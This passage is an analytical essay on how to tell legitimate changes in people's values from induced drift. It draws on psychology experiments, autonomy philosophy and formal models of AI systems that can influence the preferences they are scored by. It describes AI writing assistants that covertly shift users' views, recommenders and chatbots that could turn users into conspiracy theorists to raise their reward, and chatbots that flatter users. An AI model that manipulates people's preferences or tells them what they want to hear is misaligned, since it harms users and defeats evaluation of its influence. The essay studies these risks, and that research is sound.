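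A simple test is to tell the person the true explanation for her preference and see whether she keeps it. But people can keep a view after learning that its source was unreliable, even when they had no good reason for holding it.

In the classic 1975 demonstration, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. Regardless of their answers, they told some people that they had done very well and others that they had done badly. They then explained that the scores were fake and had been assigned at random. People given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than people given low scores rated theirs. Observers who had watched everything, including the explanation, also kept their impressions of the participants' ability.

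A likely reason is that people start explaining a result as soon as they hear it. A woman who gets a high score may remember that she has always been good at reading people, and she still has that memory after learning the score was fake. In a second experiment, the researchers told some participants about this process as well as the fake scores, which was generally enough to remove their false impressions of themselves. So disclosure can work, but it may need to cover both the influence and what it has since led people to think.

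*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments on AI writing assistants by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in all. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. Some wrote without assistance. Others saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 as they typed, all in favour of the tests, and could accept them by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the same arguments before writing without assistance.

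On a five-point scale, people who had seen the assistant's suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Reading the arguments in a list had a weaker effect, so the arguments don't fully explain the shift. The suggestions also appeared to affect the roughly 30% of people who never accepted one. About three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

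The second experiment tested whether telling people about the assistant's bias would reduce the shift in their views. The researchers recorded the views of 1,097 people and, some weeks later, asked them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others right after they finished writing. Neither message reduced the shift.

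Disclosure failed here, although correction worked well on conspiracy beliefs. One difference is that Costello and colleagues' second chatbot gave people specific reasons to drop the claims, whereas people who learn that an assistant is biased still don't know which of its arguments are bad. Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced them, and someone who accepts that a tool is biased but thinks it didn't affect her has no reason to revise her view. Participants had also written the essays themselves, and Williams-Ceci suggests that they may have adjusted their attitudes to match what they had written, or inferred their attitudes from it. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

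Not everyone who kept her new view was making a mistake. If a suggestion alerted her to a sound argument she hadn't considered, the disclosure doesn't weaken that argument. She is like Sonja after seeing the rain for herself, whereas someone who had only deferred to the assistant should now be less sure. An evaluator who expects every legitimate change to survive disclosure, or every induced one to disappear, will misjudge some cases.

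### Lasting and fading changes of both kinds

The evaluator could tell well-founded changes from induced ones by waiting if the former lasted and the latter faded. An earlier study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), shows that well-founded changes can last. The researchers asked people who believed a conspiracy theory for their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then spent about eight minutes answering that evidence or, in a control group, discussing something unrelated. Belief fell by 16.8 points more among people whose evidence was answered than in the control group. A professional fact-checker rated almost all of a sample of the chatbot's claims true.

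The researchers contacted people again after ten days and after two months. The estimated change from the end of the conversation to the two-month survey was 0.03 points, with a margin of about 2.3 points either way. Even at the edge of that margin, the original effect would have shrunk by only about a seventh. About 14% of people didn't complete the follow-up, and they may have been the ones who had gone back to their old beliefs. But even if all of them had fully gone back, the average effect would still have been 12.7 points.

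Other well-founded changes disappear. John Carey and colleagues (2022) showed people in the United States, Great Britain and Canada fact-checks of false claims about COVID-19. The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate at first, but the improvement didn't persist in later surveys, even after people had seen the fact-checks repeatedly. The corrections were still true, but people may have forgotten them.

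Induced changes also vary in how long they last. The Hong Kong chatbot that concealed its aim seems to have had some effect on people's moral ratings two weeks later, though regression to the mean may explain part of it. In the Swedish experiments with altered survey answers, about half of the shift in political views had disappeared within a week.

| | Well founded | Induced |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting | Weaker belief in a conspiracy theory two months after a chatbot answered the person's evidence (Costello and colleagues, 2024) | Moral ratings two weeks after a chatbot with a hidden aim (Teng and colleagues) |
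| Fading | More accurate beliefs about COVID-19 after a fact-check (Carey and colleagues) | Political views after researchers secretly altered people's answers (Strandberg and colleagues) |

Because there are examples in all four cells, an evaluator can't tell whether a change is legitimate from how long it lasts. Duration could still be weak evidence if well-founded changes last longer on average. In Costello and colleagues' 2026 paper, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot without safeguards argued against a theory, compared with 8% when it argued for one. The researchers wonder whether truth has an advantage in producing large or lasting changes. Testing this would require comparing accurate and misleading persuasion on the same topic and leaving the misled group uncorrected for months. That would be hard to justify for vaccines or elections, but perhaps not for a harmless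 question such as which of two forgotten composers was more original.

How long a change lasts also depends on the person's surroundings. Elsa's devotion may last because the cult keeps renewing it by praising jazz every day.

### Values that no fact can correct

Most of this evidence concerns factual beliefs. A conspiracy theory is true or false, and so is a woman's impression that she can recognise a real suicide note. Values are harder to correct because they don't consist only of factual claims. Attitudes to the death penalty involve both, since they depend partly on whether people think executions deter murder and partly on what they think a murderer deserves. This may be another reason why disclosure did so little in the writing experiment.

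Sometimes a value depends on a factual belief that an evaluator can correct. Correcting Ruth's belief about strangers restored her concern for them. If it hadn't, the evaluator could have concluded that something besides the reports was sustaining her new attitude. Elsa's love of jazz may not depend on any such belief. If it doesn't, the evaluator can only tell her about the cult's methods, which she may already know, or see whether she still loves jazz after some time away from them.

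Breakey describes a case in which even this would reveal nothing. Amy's parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. She is now an adult, years free of that pressure, and still loves the game. She knows how her preference began, so there is nothing to disclose, and it doesn't seem to rest on a false belief. Breakey argues that stopping her from playing now would harm her, however her love of tennis began. An evaluator who met her today and looked only for fading or correction couldn't distinguish her from a woman who took up tennis because a friend invited her. The evaluator would find the difference only by applying the exit test to Amy's childhood, when she couldn't refuse to practise.

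## Asking the person before and after the change

If an evaluator asked Amy whether she is glad she became a tennis player, she would probably say yes. But she would be judging as someone who loves tennis, and her childhood made her love it. At eight, when her parents were sending her back on court, she might have said no, based on values she no longer holds.

*Later endorsement* is approval a person gives after her values change, and *prior consent* is approval she gives beforehand, either to the change itself or to how it will come about. Neither answer is neutral. An evaluator can still learn from both, but has to know what else could have produced each answer.

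### Approving of one's own desires

Most philosophical work on later endorsement goes back to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may have a first-order desire for a cigarette and a second-order desire to stop wanting cigarettes. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who both crave the drug and can't help taking it. One hates his craving and struggles against it, while the other is happy to be an addict and would try to restore the craving if it weakened. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict has made the desire his own, while the craving that moves the unwilling addict is in some sense alien to him.

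Applied to values, this means that a value belongs to a person when she approves of having it. Elsa meets that standard as well as Daniel does, as long as she is pleased to venerate jazz. Frankfurt accepted results of this kind, writing in 1975 that how a person came to identify with her desires makes no difference to whether she acts freely. But he was explaining freedom and responsibility, and his view doesn't imply that the cult treated Elsa acceptably.

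The usual objection is that an influencer can implant the approval along with the desire. Alfred Mele gives a well-known example in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about many other things. The dean wants more work out of Beth, so he secretly has brainwashers erase her competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now loves philosophy above everything, and when she thinks it over, she approves of that love as fully as Ann approves of hers. Looking for approval at a third or fourth level doesn't help, because the brainwashers could have copied that from Ann too.

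Mele concludes that how a person came to have her values matters. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life and left her with values she can't get rid of. He makes an exception for someone who arranges such a process herself, so he would judge Beth's case differently if she had hired the brainwashers.

A defender of Frankfurt can reply that Ann and Beth now think alike, so it is odd to call only one of them autonomous. An evaluator doesn't have to settle whether Beth is now as autonomous as Ann. Even if she is, the dean changed her values by a process that nobody should accept, and her approval is not evidence that the process was acceptable.

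### Asking about the way the value formed

John Christman's answer was to ask about the process as well as the desire. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a paper first printed in 1993, discusses the three conditions that Christman set for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire:

1. She didn't resist the desire as it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to how it was developing.
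2. Her lack of resistance doesn't come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Daniel meets all three, since he noticed he was learning to like jazz and kept going. Beth presumably fails the first, because she would have resisted the brainwashing if she had noticed it.

Christman's later work emphasized how the person now reacts when she looks back. On this view, she is autonomous if sustained reflection on her life wouldn't leave her alienated from the value, even if she couldn't give it up. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of *The Politics of Persons*, the book in which he develops this view, quotes his definition of alienation as "feeling constrained by the trait and wanting decidedly to repudiate it". The reviewer objects that hypothetical reflection is too weak a requirement. A man who has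 never examined his life could count as autonomous because of what he would think if he did. An evaluator can avoid this problem by asking people to reflect and seeing what they say.

Christman's change also lowers the standard from approval to the absence of rejection, and Quante (2013) criticises him for it in *Autonomous by Default*. Someone like Finley, who may just shrug when asked about the recommender, would meet the lower standard but not the higher one. The lower standard seems more realistic, because most people have no opinion about how they came by most of their values, but we learn less when someone meets it.

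### When the influence also shapes the reaction

Under Christman's second condition, Elsa's lack of objection does not count if a cult has left her too drugged or exhausted to think about how she came to love jazz. A subtler cult would let her think, but it might spend the first month teaching recruits that most people are too timid to appreciate beauty without help, and that a drug which opens them up to it is a gift. Elsa could then look back when she was rested and sober, know everything the cult had done, reason without a mistake, and still feel grateful.

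Elsa is reflecting, and the cult has only supplied some of the values she reflects with, as Daniel's parents did when they taught him that difficult things can be worth the effort. Christman could say that the cult's teaching inhibits self-reflection, but if we count every such lesson as an inhibition, nobody passes his test.

We could instead apply Christman's test again and ask how Elsa came to approve of drugs as a route to beauty. If she learned that from the cult, we can ask how she came to accept the cult as a teacher. If we keep going, we eventually reach standards she held before she met the cult. So to check an endorsement that the cult may have shaped, we should find out what the earlier Elsa would have said.

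Elsa likes the person she became after a cult changed her preferences with drugs and other techniques. An evaluator can separate her opinion of the methods from her opinion of the result by asking whether she would mind if another group used the same methods to make people love military marches. If she would mind, she probably excuses the cult's methods because she likes how she turned out. If she wouldn't, she does approve of the methods, and the evaluator has to ask where that approval came from.

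The problem extends beyond cults to governments. Christman explains in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that, in the liberal tradition, state power is legitimate only if citizens can freely support it, which requires that they can reflect critically on their own values. If a government could produce support in its citizens, surveys would show high approval, but that approval would not be evidence of its legitimacy.

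### Preferences about how one changes

People often have views in advance about how they would like to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* gives the example of one of its authors, who dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gave him a taste for mushrooms would help him, while one that kept him on the food he already likes would hold him back. The paper argues that measuring only how far a recommender has moved people from some baseline can't show whether the change is welcome, because one user may want a shift that another, moved just as far, does not.

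It proposes that a recommender should predict how an item will change the user and ask her permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. A recommender could also show users its inferences about them. Someone who learns that the system has classed her as a fan of 1970s musicals can say whether she wants to keep that taste.

The paper concedes that this wouldn't end manipulation, because a recommender could first change which kinds of changes the user will accept and then get her sincere permission for the rest. An evaluator therefore needs to know what she would have accepted before the influencer had any contact with her. A record of this should stay useful for a while, since the paper takes preferences about one's preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones, though even these can change, for example after a serious illness.

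Even an early record doesn't automatically settle what a person really wants. On many theories, her true interests are what she would want with full information, time to think and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues reply that choosing those conditions already expresses a preference about one's preferences. Some people feel most themselves when calm, but others feel their real preferences come out when they are emotional. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak preference about one's preferences shouldn't override a strong ordinary one. If a woman mildly wishes she cared less about football but loves going to matches, we shouldn't conclude that her love of football is a fault for someone else to correct.

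### Consenting to an unknown experience

Prior consent is less useful if people can't tell what they are consenting to. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people face this problem in some of the biggest choices they make. One of her examples is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they say it is wonderful but that you can't understand it until you are one.

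Paul argues that some experiences teach us something we can't learn any other way. People don't know what durian tastes like until they taste it, and Paul thinks the same is true of having a child. So someone deciding whether to have a child can't compare her life with and without one, because she doesn't know what life with one would be like. Paul also argues that having a child may change what the person cares about. Even if she could foresee her life as a parent in every detail, she would still have to decide whether to judge it by her current preferences or by the ones she would have then.

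Paul argues that if she asks other parents, their reports won't tell her how she herself would respond. As with Elsa, the vampires' enthusiasm may also be an effect of becoming vampires. Paul suggests that people facing such choices should instead ask whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they will become.

Paul's argument weakens consent to an outcome more than consent to a method. A woman who can't imagine what being a mother would be like can still say that she doesn't want anyone to lie to her about it, or to threaten to leave her if she refuses. An evaluator who wants to give prior consent some weight should therefore ask mostly about methods. This won't always work, because some methods are transformative too. Someone who has never taken a psychedelic drug may not really know what she is agreeing to when she lets a therapist give her one.

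Agnes Callard offers another reply in *Aspiration* (2018). *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* lists her alongside Paul among philosophers who deny that decisions that change the self have any rational basis, but her book defends the rationality of trying to acquire a value. She points out that people rarely acquire one in a single leap. A student who signs up for a music appreciation course doesn't yet hear what is good about the music, but she has a partial grasp of its value and knows that her grasp is partial. Callard calls her an *aspirant* and says she acts on *proleptic* reasons, which anticipate a better understanding she doesn't have yet.

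Daniel is an aspirant. If someone had asked him after that first concert whether he agreed to become a jazz lover, he couldn't have given fully informed consent. He could have said that jazz seemed to have something to it and he wanted to find out what. After a few weeks he could have said more. He consented through a series of small decisions to continue, each of which he understood better than the last.

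A cult can imitate this by telling recruits that they will understand everything later, but it can't so easily imitate the growing understanding. An evaluator can ask an aspirant at several points what she has come to see, and whether she could still conclude that what she is pursuing has no value. If after six months she can only say that the leaders will explain it when she is ready, she has been trusting them and has made little progress toward seeing the value for herself.

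### Changes nobody sought

Many good changes begin without any aspiration to change. Suppose a man drives his elderly neighbour to hospital every week because nobody else will, and after a year he cares much more about old people than he used to. He never consented to this change, and nobody could have asked him to, because nobody foresaw it. If legitimacy required prior consent to each change, this one would be illegitimate, along with most of what people learn from friendship, illness and work.

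Consent to a kind of process covers more changes than consent to a particular change. The man could have said beforehand that he didn't mind if things that happened to him changed what he cared about, as long as nobody was secretly engineering them. Most people would probably agree to something like that. It would cover his change even though he had never considered it.

Finley's case is harder because the recommender both introduced them to new music and steered their tastes to keep them watching. They might have agreed in advance to the first and refused the second. From this we can learn which facts about the recommender matter to Finley, but not whether the change was legitimate.

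### Scoring an AI system by a person who changes

We can use the dynamic-reward models introduced at the start to calculate what happens when an AI system serves the person's earlier self or her later one. $R_\theta$ still scores an event by what the person cares about in state of mind $\theta$.

In one of the examples, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. If each step is a day, the two versions of Bob score a day as follows.

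| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Each Bob also has a view about the days when he would be the other Bob. Natural Bob doesn't want conspiracy theories on those days, even though he would like them by then.

We can now add up the scores over a period of $H$ days, with $e_t$ standing for what happens on day $t$. The total depends on which Bob does the scoring:

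$$\text{initial: } \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(e_t) \qquad \text{current: } \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(e_t) \qquad \text{final: } \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(e_t)$$

If Bob starts in his natural state and the period is three days, the totals are:

| Preferences used to score | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 | −300 |
| Current | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final | 30 | 300 |

A system that maximises Bob's final score will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because by the end he approves of everything it did, including the first day, which he hated at the time. It would do so even over a single day, since this scores 100 and the alternative scores 10. Scoring by final preferences rewards influence because the system can shape the preferences used to score it. The paper compares this score with the usual method of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading it.

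Using Bob's current preferences, which the paper compares to training a recommender on clicks, protects him a little more. Over two days, doing nothing still scores higher, by 20 to 0. From the third day on, the system gains by accepting his initial anger in exchange for his later enthusiasm.

Scoring by current preferences can even lead a system to do something that no version of the person wants. Suppose someone at first rates a day on which the system leaves her alone 5 and a day on which it influences her 0. Once the system has changed her, she is easier to please and rates the same two kinds of day 25 and 20. Both versions of her would rather be left alone. But leaving her alone for three days scores 15, while influencing her for two days and then stopping scores 45 (0 + 20 + 25).

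Optimizing for Bob's initial preferences works if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants, the best way to satisfy those preferences is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he later stops believing them, the system will draw him back, because it still optimizes for what he wanted at the start. A therapy chatbot built this way would likewise keep a patient in unhealthy habits of thought if he approved of them when he started using it.

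But serving a person's initial preferences doesn't always keep him as he was. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even after he comes to hate being a poet.

If one Bob can adjust his scores to get his way, so can the other, and they can keep answering each other with more extreme scores indefinitely. This is the problem with saying that natural Bob should have scored becoming a conspiracy theorist much lower than −100, which would protect him whichever way we added up the days.

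### Requiring every self to agree

An alternative is to ask both selves. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge, meaning a small change in how a choice is presented, is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objected in 2022 that the nudge may have manipulated them into judging it that way, and suggested that they should approve of it both before and after. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* extends this idea to an AI system that acts many times. Its way of behaving, $\pi$, has to be at least as good as doing nothing by the lights of every self that the person could become:

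$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

$EU_\theta$ is the expected total score under the preferences $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the rule then excludes any that could be improved for one self without making another worse off.

The rule allows influence only when all the selves agree, which protects Bob. If the system shows him conspiracy theories on $k$ of the three days, natural Bob's total is $30 - 110k$, so even one showing is worse than none, and natural Bob vetoes it. Taylor, by contrast, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which is better, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the system may push Taylor toward either.

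Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be keen on once she has more energy. The scores and probabilities are exactly the same as Bob's, so the rule forbids the nudge. Yet many people would think that Diana's trainer should nudge her and that Bob's system should leave him alone. No formula that uses only these scores can give both answers. The cases differ in how the influence works and whether the person has good reason to accept the change, and the scores leave out both.

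Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often recommend it in real situations. This is partly because the rule gives a veto to every self the person could become, including ones that never exist. If some technique could turn Diana into a woman who hated exercise, that woman could veto the trainer's help now.

It would be less strict to take a weighted average of what the selves want, as Pettigrew proposes for people's own decisions in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). If natural Bob gets a weight of $w$ and the conspiracy theorist gets $1 - w$, never showing the theories comes out ahead when

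$$30w - 300(1 - w) > -300w + 300(1 - w)$$

which is true when $w$ is above about 0.65. An equal vote would make Bob a conspiracy theorist. So someone has to choose the weights, and the two Bobs would choose differently. The calculation also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both of them.

The models' inventors acknowledge another limitation. Each scoring function rates events, so a person can't directly rate the move from one state of mind to another. After his first concert, Daniel might have rated another evening of jazz at −5 and still wanted to become someone who enjoyed it. Unless his score includes that wish, the rule would stop a friend from taking him.

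Kanwal and Tran build on these models in their 2026 paper by adding conditions that a system has to meet. One is *reflective endorsement*:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) < \varepsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is everything that happened, $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at the end, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ is how dissatisfied she is when she looks back. The condition sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on her dissatisfaction. It uses her final preferences, so it has the same weakness as the final score, and Bob the conspiracy theorist meets it because he is perfectly satisfied.

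They add a condition that a system mustn't make a person's factual errors worse, which would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories are false. A system that made him care only about his career, without telling him anything untrue, could meet both conditions. Only their separate limit on total influence would then restrict it. They also limit conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values. This could count against aspirants like Daniel, who was in conflict for weeks, while a thorough cult might leave Elsa with no inner conflict.

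Kanwal and Tran mention the option of requiring endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment. That seems better, because natural Bob's objection on the first day would then count.

### A procedure

Suppose Ruth is about to start using a new chatbot and agrees to help an evaluator. Before her first conversation, the evaluator should record:

1. What she values now, measured before anyone asks her to give reasons.
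2. How she would like to change, how she would hate to change, and what she is merely curious about.
3. Which methods she would accept. The questions should be concrete: an argument she can check, true but one-sided information, daily repetition, flattery, a hidden aim.
4. What she thinks about influences she doesn't seek out.
5. When she wants someone to check on her, and what should make her stop.

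Somebody other than the chatbot's maker should keep the record, since an influencer with access to it could alter it.

Afterwards, the evaluator should measure her values again and then ask, in this order:

1. Is she glad to have the values she has now?
2. Does she still accept the change once she knows in detail how it came about?
3. Would she accept the same method if it had produced a value she dislikes?
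4. When she reads her earlier answers, can she explain what her earlier self had missed, or does she just find those answers foolish?

These questions are worth repeating after she has spent some weeks away from the chatbot. The choice-blindness experiments showed that people can sincerely defend views they never held, so a fluent answer to the first question doesn't prove much, and the second and third matter more.

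Usually nobody recorded the person's view before the change. The evaluator can then look for old diaries and messages, or describe the process to people who resemble Ruth as she was and haven't used the chatbot, and ask whether they would agree to it. If nine out of ten would refuse, she probably would have refused too. This is weaker evidence than her own answer, because she may have been among the few who would agree.

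The table shows how to read the answers about the way the change came about.

| Before | After | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Good evidence of a legitimate change, if she knew what she was agreeing to and the influencer hadn't already shaped her first answer |
| Accepts | Rejects | A broken promise, poor information beforehand, or an honest disappointment |
| Refuses | Rejects | Good evidence of induced drift if an influencer was responsible |
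| Refuses | Accepts | Either growth or successful manipulation |

When a person accepted a change beforehand but rejects it now, the evaluator should compare what she agreed to with what happened. Elsa agreed only to a few meetings, so if she later left the cult and condemned it, her early consent would not justify the drugs. But if Derek knew that poetry might make him miserable and chose it anyway, his regret doesn't show that anyone wronged him.

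A person's new values may be well founded even if she refused the process beforehand and still rejects it afterward. For example, a man whose colleague forces him to watch a film about a slaughterhouse may resent it for the rest of his life and still be right to give up meat.

The last combination is the hardest. Bob fits it, and so does Elsa if the cult taught her to be grateful. So does the young Russian nobleman in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), who will inherit large estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. He is afraid that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her. Suppose that in middle age he does beg her. He may have grown selfish among rich friends, or he may have learned something about farming that would have changed his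 mind at 25 as well. In either case, his younger self would reject the change and his older self accepts it. To find out which happened, his wife would have to ask what he has learned and check whether it is true.

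## Testing the change against the other side of the argument

The nobleman's wife could also present him with the argument he would have made at 25. If he has considered it and can explain why what he has learned since matters more, there is more reason to count his new view as his own. If his rich friends have kept him from hearing it for twenty years, neither he nor his wife can tell yet whether he would still hold the view after hearing it.

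John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of this idea in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that someone who knows only her own side of a question has no good grounds for preferring that side, because she can't say what is wrong with the other. Her view may be right, but she might hold it just as firmly if it were wrong and nobody had told her.

### Choosing and presenting the objections

The result depends heavily on who chooses the objections. Someone who had encouraged the change would pick weak ones, and an opponent might pick some that are persuasive but misleading. To test Ruth's new ambition, an evaluator could collect objections from people who gave up demanding careers, ask ambitious people which they find hardest to answer, and have a third party check the facts.

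Mill also thought people should hear objections from somebody who believes them, not just from their own teachers, who supply the replies at the same time. But a believer may also be charming or intimidating, and Ruth might give way for reasons unrelated to the argument. A chatbot could be worse, since the ones that argued about conspiracy theories moved people about equally far in either direction. A written statement by someone who holds the opposing view avoids most of these problems, though Ruth can't question it.

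The order of the arguments can matter too. *Dwelling on the bad*, which reanalyses three earlier studies and adds two new experiments, reports that people give more weight to negative arguments than to positive ones, and that what they hear first affects how they take what follows. Ruth's final view could therefore depend on which side she hears first. An evaluator testing a group should give half of them one order and half the other.

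If the evaluator tests Ruth straight after the change, her new view may be about to fade on its own. After several months, she may have forgotten the arguments that moved her or found better ones. With a group, the evaluator can test half the people early and half late.

The evaluator should also decide in advance what will count as a view surviving the objections. Suppose Ruth rates the importance of achievement at 5 out of 6 and drops to 4.5 after reading the objections. She has kept most of her view, and a small drop may be a reasonable response to a good objection. Someone whose rating never moves may have answered every objection, or may not have considered them. One way to find out is to ask her to explain an objection in terms that someone who holds it would accept.

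### Allowing for a second push

Strong objections can weaken almost any view, including views that nobody induced. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, asked Dutch students how far they believed that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that it is very important to invest in education. On a 15-point scale, students who had received no preparation averaged 13.1. Between two and seven days later, they read strong arguments against both beliefs, and their average fell to 10.9. The researchers then told them that the arguments had been invented for the experiment. Yielding to objections is therefore not a reliable sign of induced drift, since presumably nobody had manipulated these students into valuing education.

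The test therefore needs a comparison group whose views the influencer didn't change. In an invented example, a chatbot has raised people's ratings of achievement by one point.

| | Before the objections | After the objections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who used the chatbot | 4.0 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| Similar people who didn't | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The objections shrank the gap between the groups from 1.0 to 0.9, so nine-tenths of the chatbot's effect survived. An evaluator who looked only at the first row would think that 60% of the effect had been undone, because that row doesn't show that the objections also lowered the ratings of people the chatbot had never influenced.

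This comparison is imperfect because people who rate achievement at 3.0 already half agree with the objections and may have less reason to move. A third group, who rate achievement at 4.0 for reasons of their own, would help. If their average rating drops by only 0.2, the chatbot's users hold the value less firmly than others who rate it as highly. But that might only be because the value is new to them, as jazz once was to Daniel.

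### Deliberative polls as a standard

A comparison group shows only how far the objections moved people. To estimate where a fair hearing of both sides would have taken them, researchers can use a *deliberative poll*. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, then answer the survey again.

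In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used four such polls, held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, as a standard for judging the influence of chatbots. They asked 4,088 Americans for their opinions on 65 proposals from the polls. Some proposals concerned taxes, voting or energy, but 36 concerned how chatbots should behave.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the chatbot, for ten minutes on average. The chatbots had no instructions to persuade anyone. The rest, the control group, talked with theirs about travel.

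About 44% of the people who discussed a topic said that the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points for the political proposals and 1.30 for those about chatbots, though some of this must be noise. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average shift with that in the deliberative poll. The two were positively associated for both the political proposals ($p = 0.02$) and those about chatbots ($p = 0.01$), meaning that the chatbots tended to move people in the same direction as deliberation had moved others. The pattern held within groups with different party loyalties or starting opinions.

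They found no such association in the control group ($p = 0.46$ and $p = 0.26$) and conclude that discussing the topic was what mattered. That is plausible, but the control group was only a third as large as the other group, so its averages were noisier and an association would have been harder to detect.

The six models had very similar effects, even though people enjoyed some much more than others. Participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate and compelling and rated GPT-5 much lower, so their ratings were a poor guide to how much a model had influenced them.

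The averages hide a difference in how opinions spread out.

| Change on the 0–10 scale | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

Suppose, for example, that two people rate a proposal 4 and 6. If a discussion moves them to 5.5 and 6.5, their average rises by one point and the gap between them shrinks from two points to one. If a chatbot instead leaves the first person at 4 and moves the second to 8, the average rises by the same amount, but the gap grows to four points.

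Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than fellow citizens with opposing views would. If so, many participants heard less of the other side than people in the polls did. The researchers didn't test this explanation. The widening is also uncertain. It was statistically significant within the chatbot group, but the difference between that group and the control group was not ($p = 0.07$). The change in the gap between the parties could also easily be due to chance.

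The researchers call their benchmark procedural, because people can accept it without agreeing on where opinions should end up. But the benchmark compares results, and they warn that a chatbot could produce the same shifts as a poll by very different means. They also say developers shouldn't train models to match the polls. A chatbot could match them perfectly by telling users what the poll participants had concluded and flattering anyone who agreed.

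The polls have limitations too. Experts have to decide what goes into the briefing materials, and nobody can be wholly neutral in doing so. Results also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. All the participants were American, and the ideal of deliberation behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy.

A chatbot might also give people good information that the poll participants lacked, in which case moving people's views in the opposite direction from the poll could be an improvement. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large differences one by one and worrying most about those that benefit the company behind the chatbot. For instance, it would be concerning if a model made people more favorable to loose rules for chatbots than deliberation did, because its maker could benefit from such rules.

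The benchmark also covers opinions about policies and not lasting values, so it can't settle Ruth's case.

### Preparing someone for the objections

A view may survive strong objections because the influencer prepared the person to resist them. In 1961 the psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis proposed that people can develop resistance to persuasion much as the body develops resistance to a virus. An *inoculation* message presents weakened arguments against something a person believes and then refutes them. The person learns that others may attack her view, which motivates her to think of arguments for it.

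The experiment with Dutch students was a replication of theirs, with 679 participants. One group first read inoculation messages about the two beliefs, another read messages that only supported the beliefs, and others received no preparation. A few days later, everyone read the same strong attacks.

| Preparation | Before the attack | After the attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
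| Supportive message | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

The students who had read only supporting arguments were the most convinced at first, but they also lost the most conviction. Someone who wants to instill a lasting value therefore has a reason to mention opposing arguments, as long as they are presented in a weak form.

Fransen and colleagues measure resistance by the size of the drop, which makes inoculation look somewhat stronger than it was because the inoculated students started lower. Their drop was 0.8 to 1.0 points smaller than the other groups', but they ended up 0.5 to 0.6 points higher. The protection was clear for education, but for antibiotics the inoculated students did not resist significantly better than those with no preparation.

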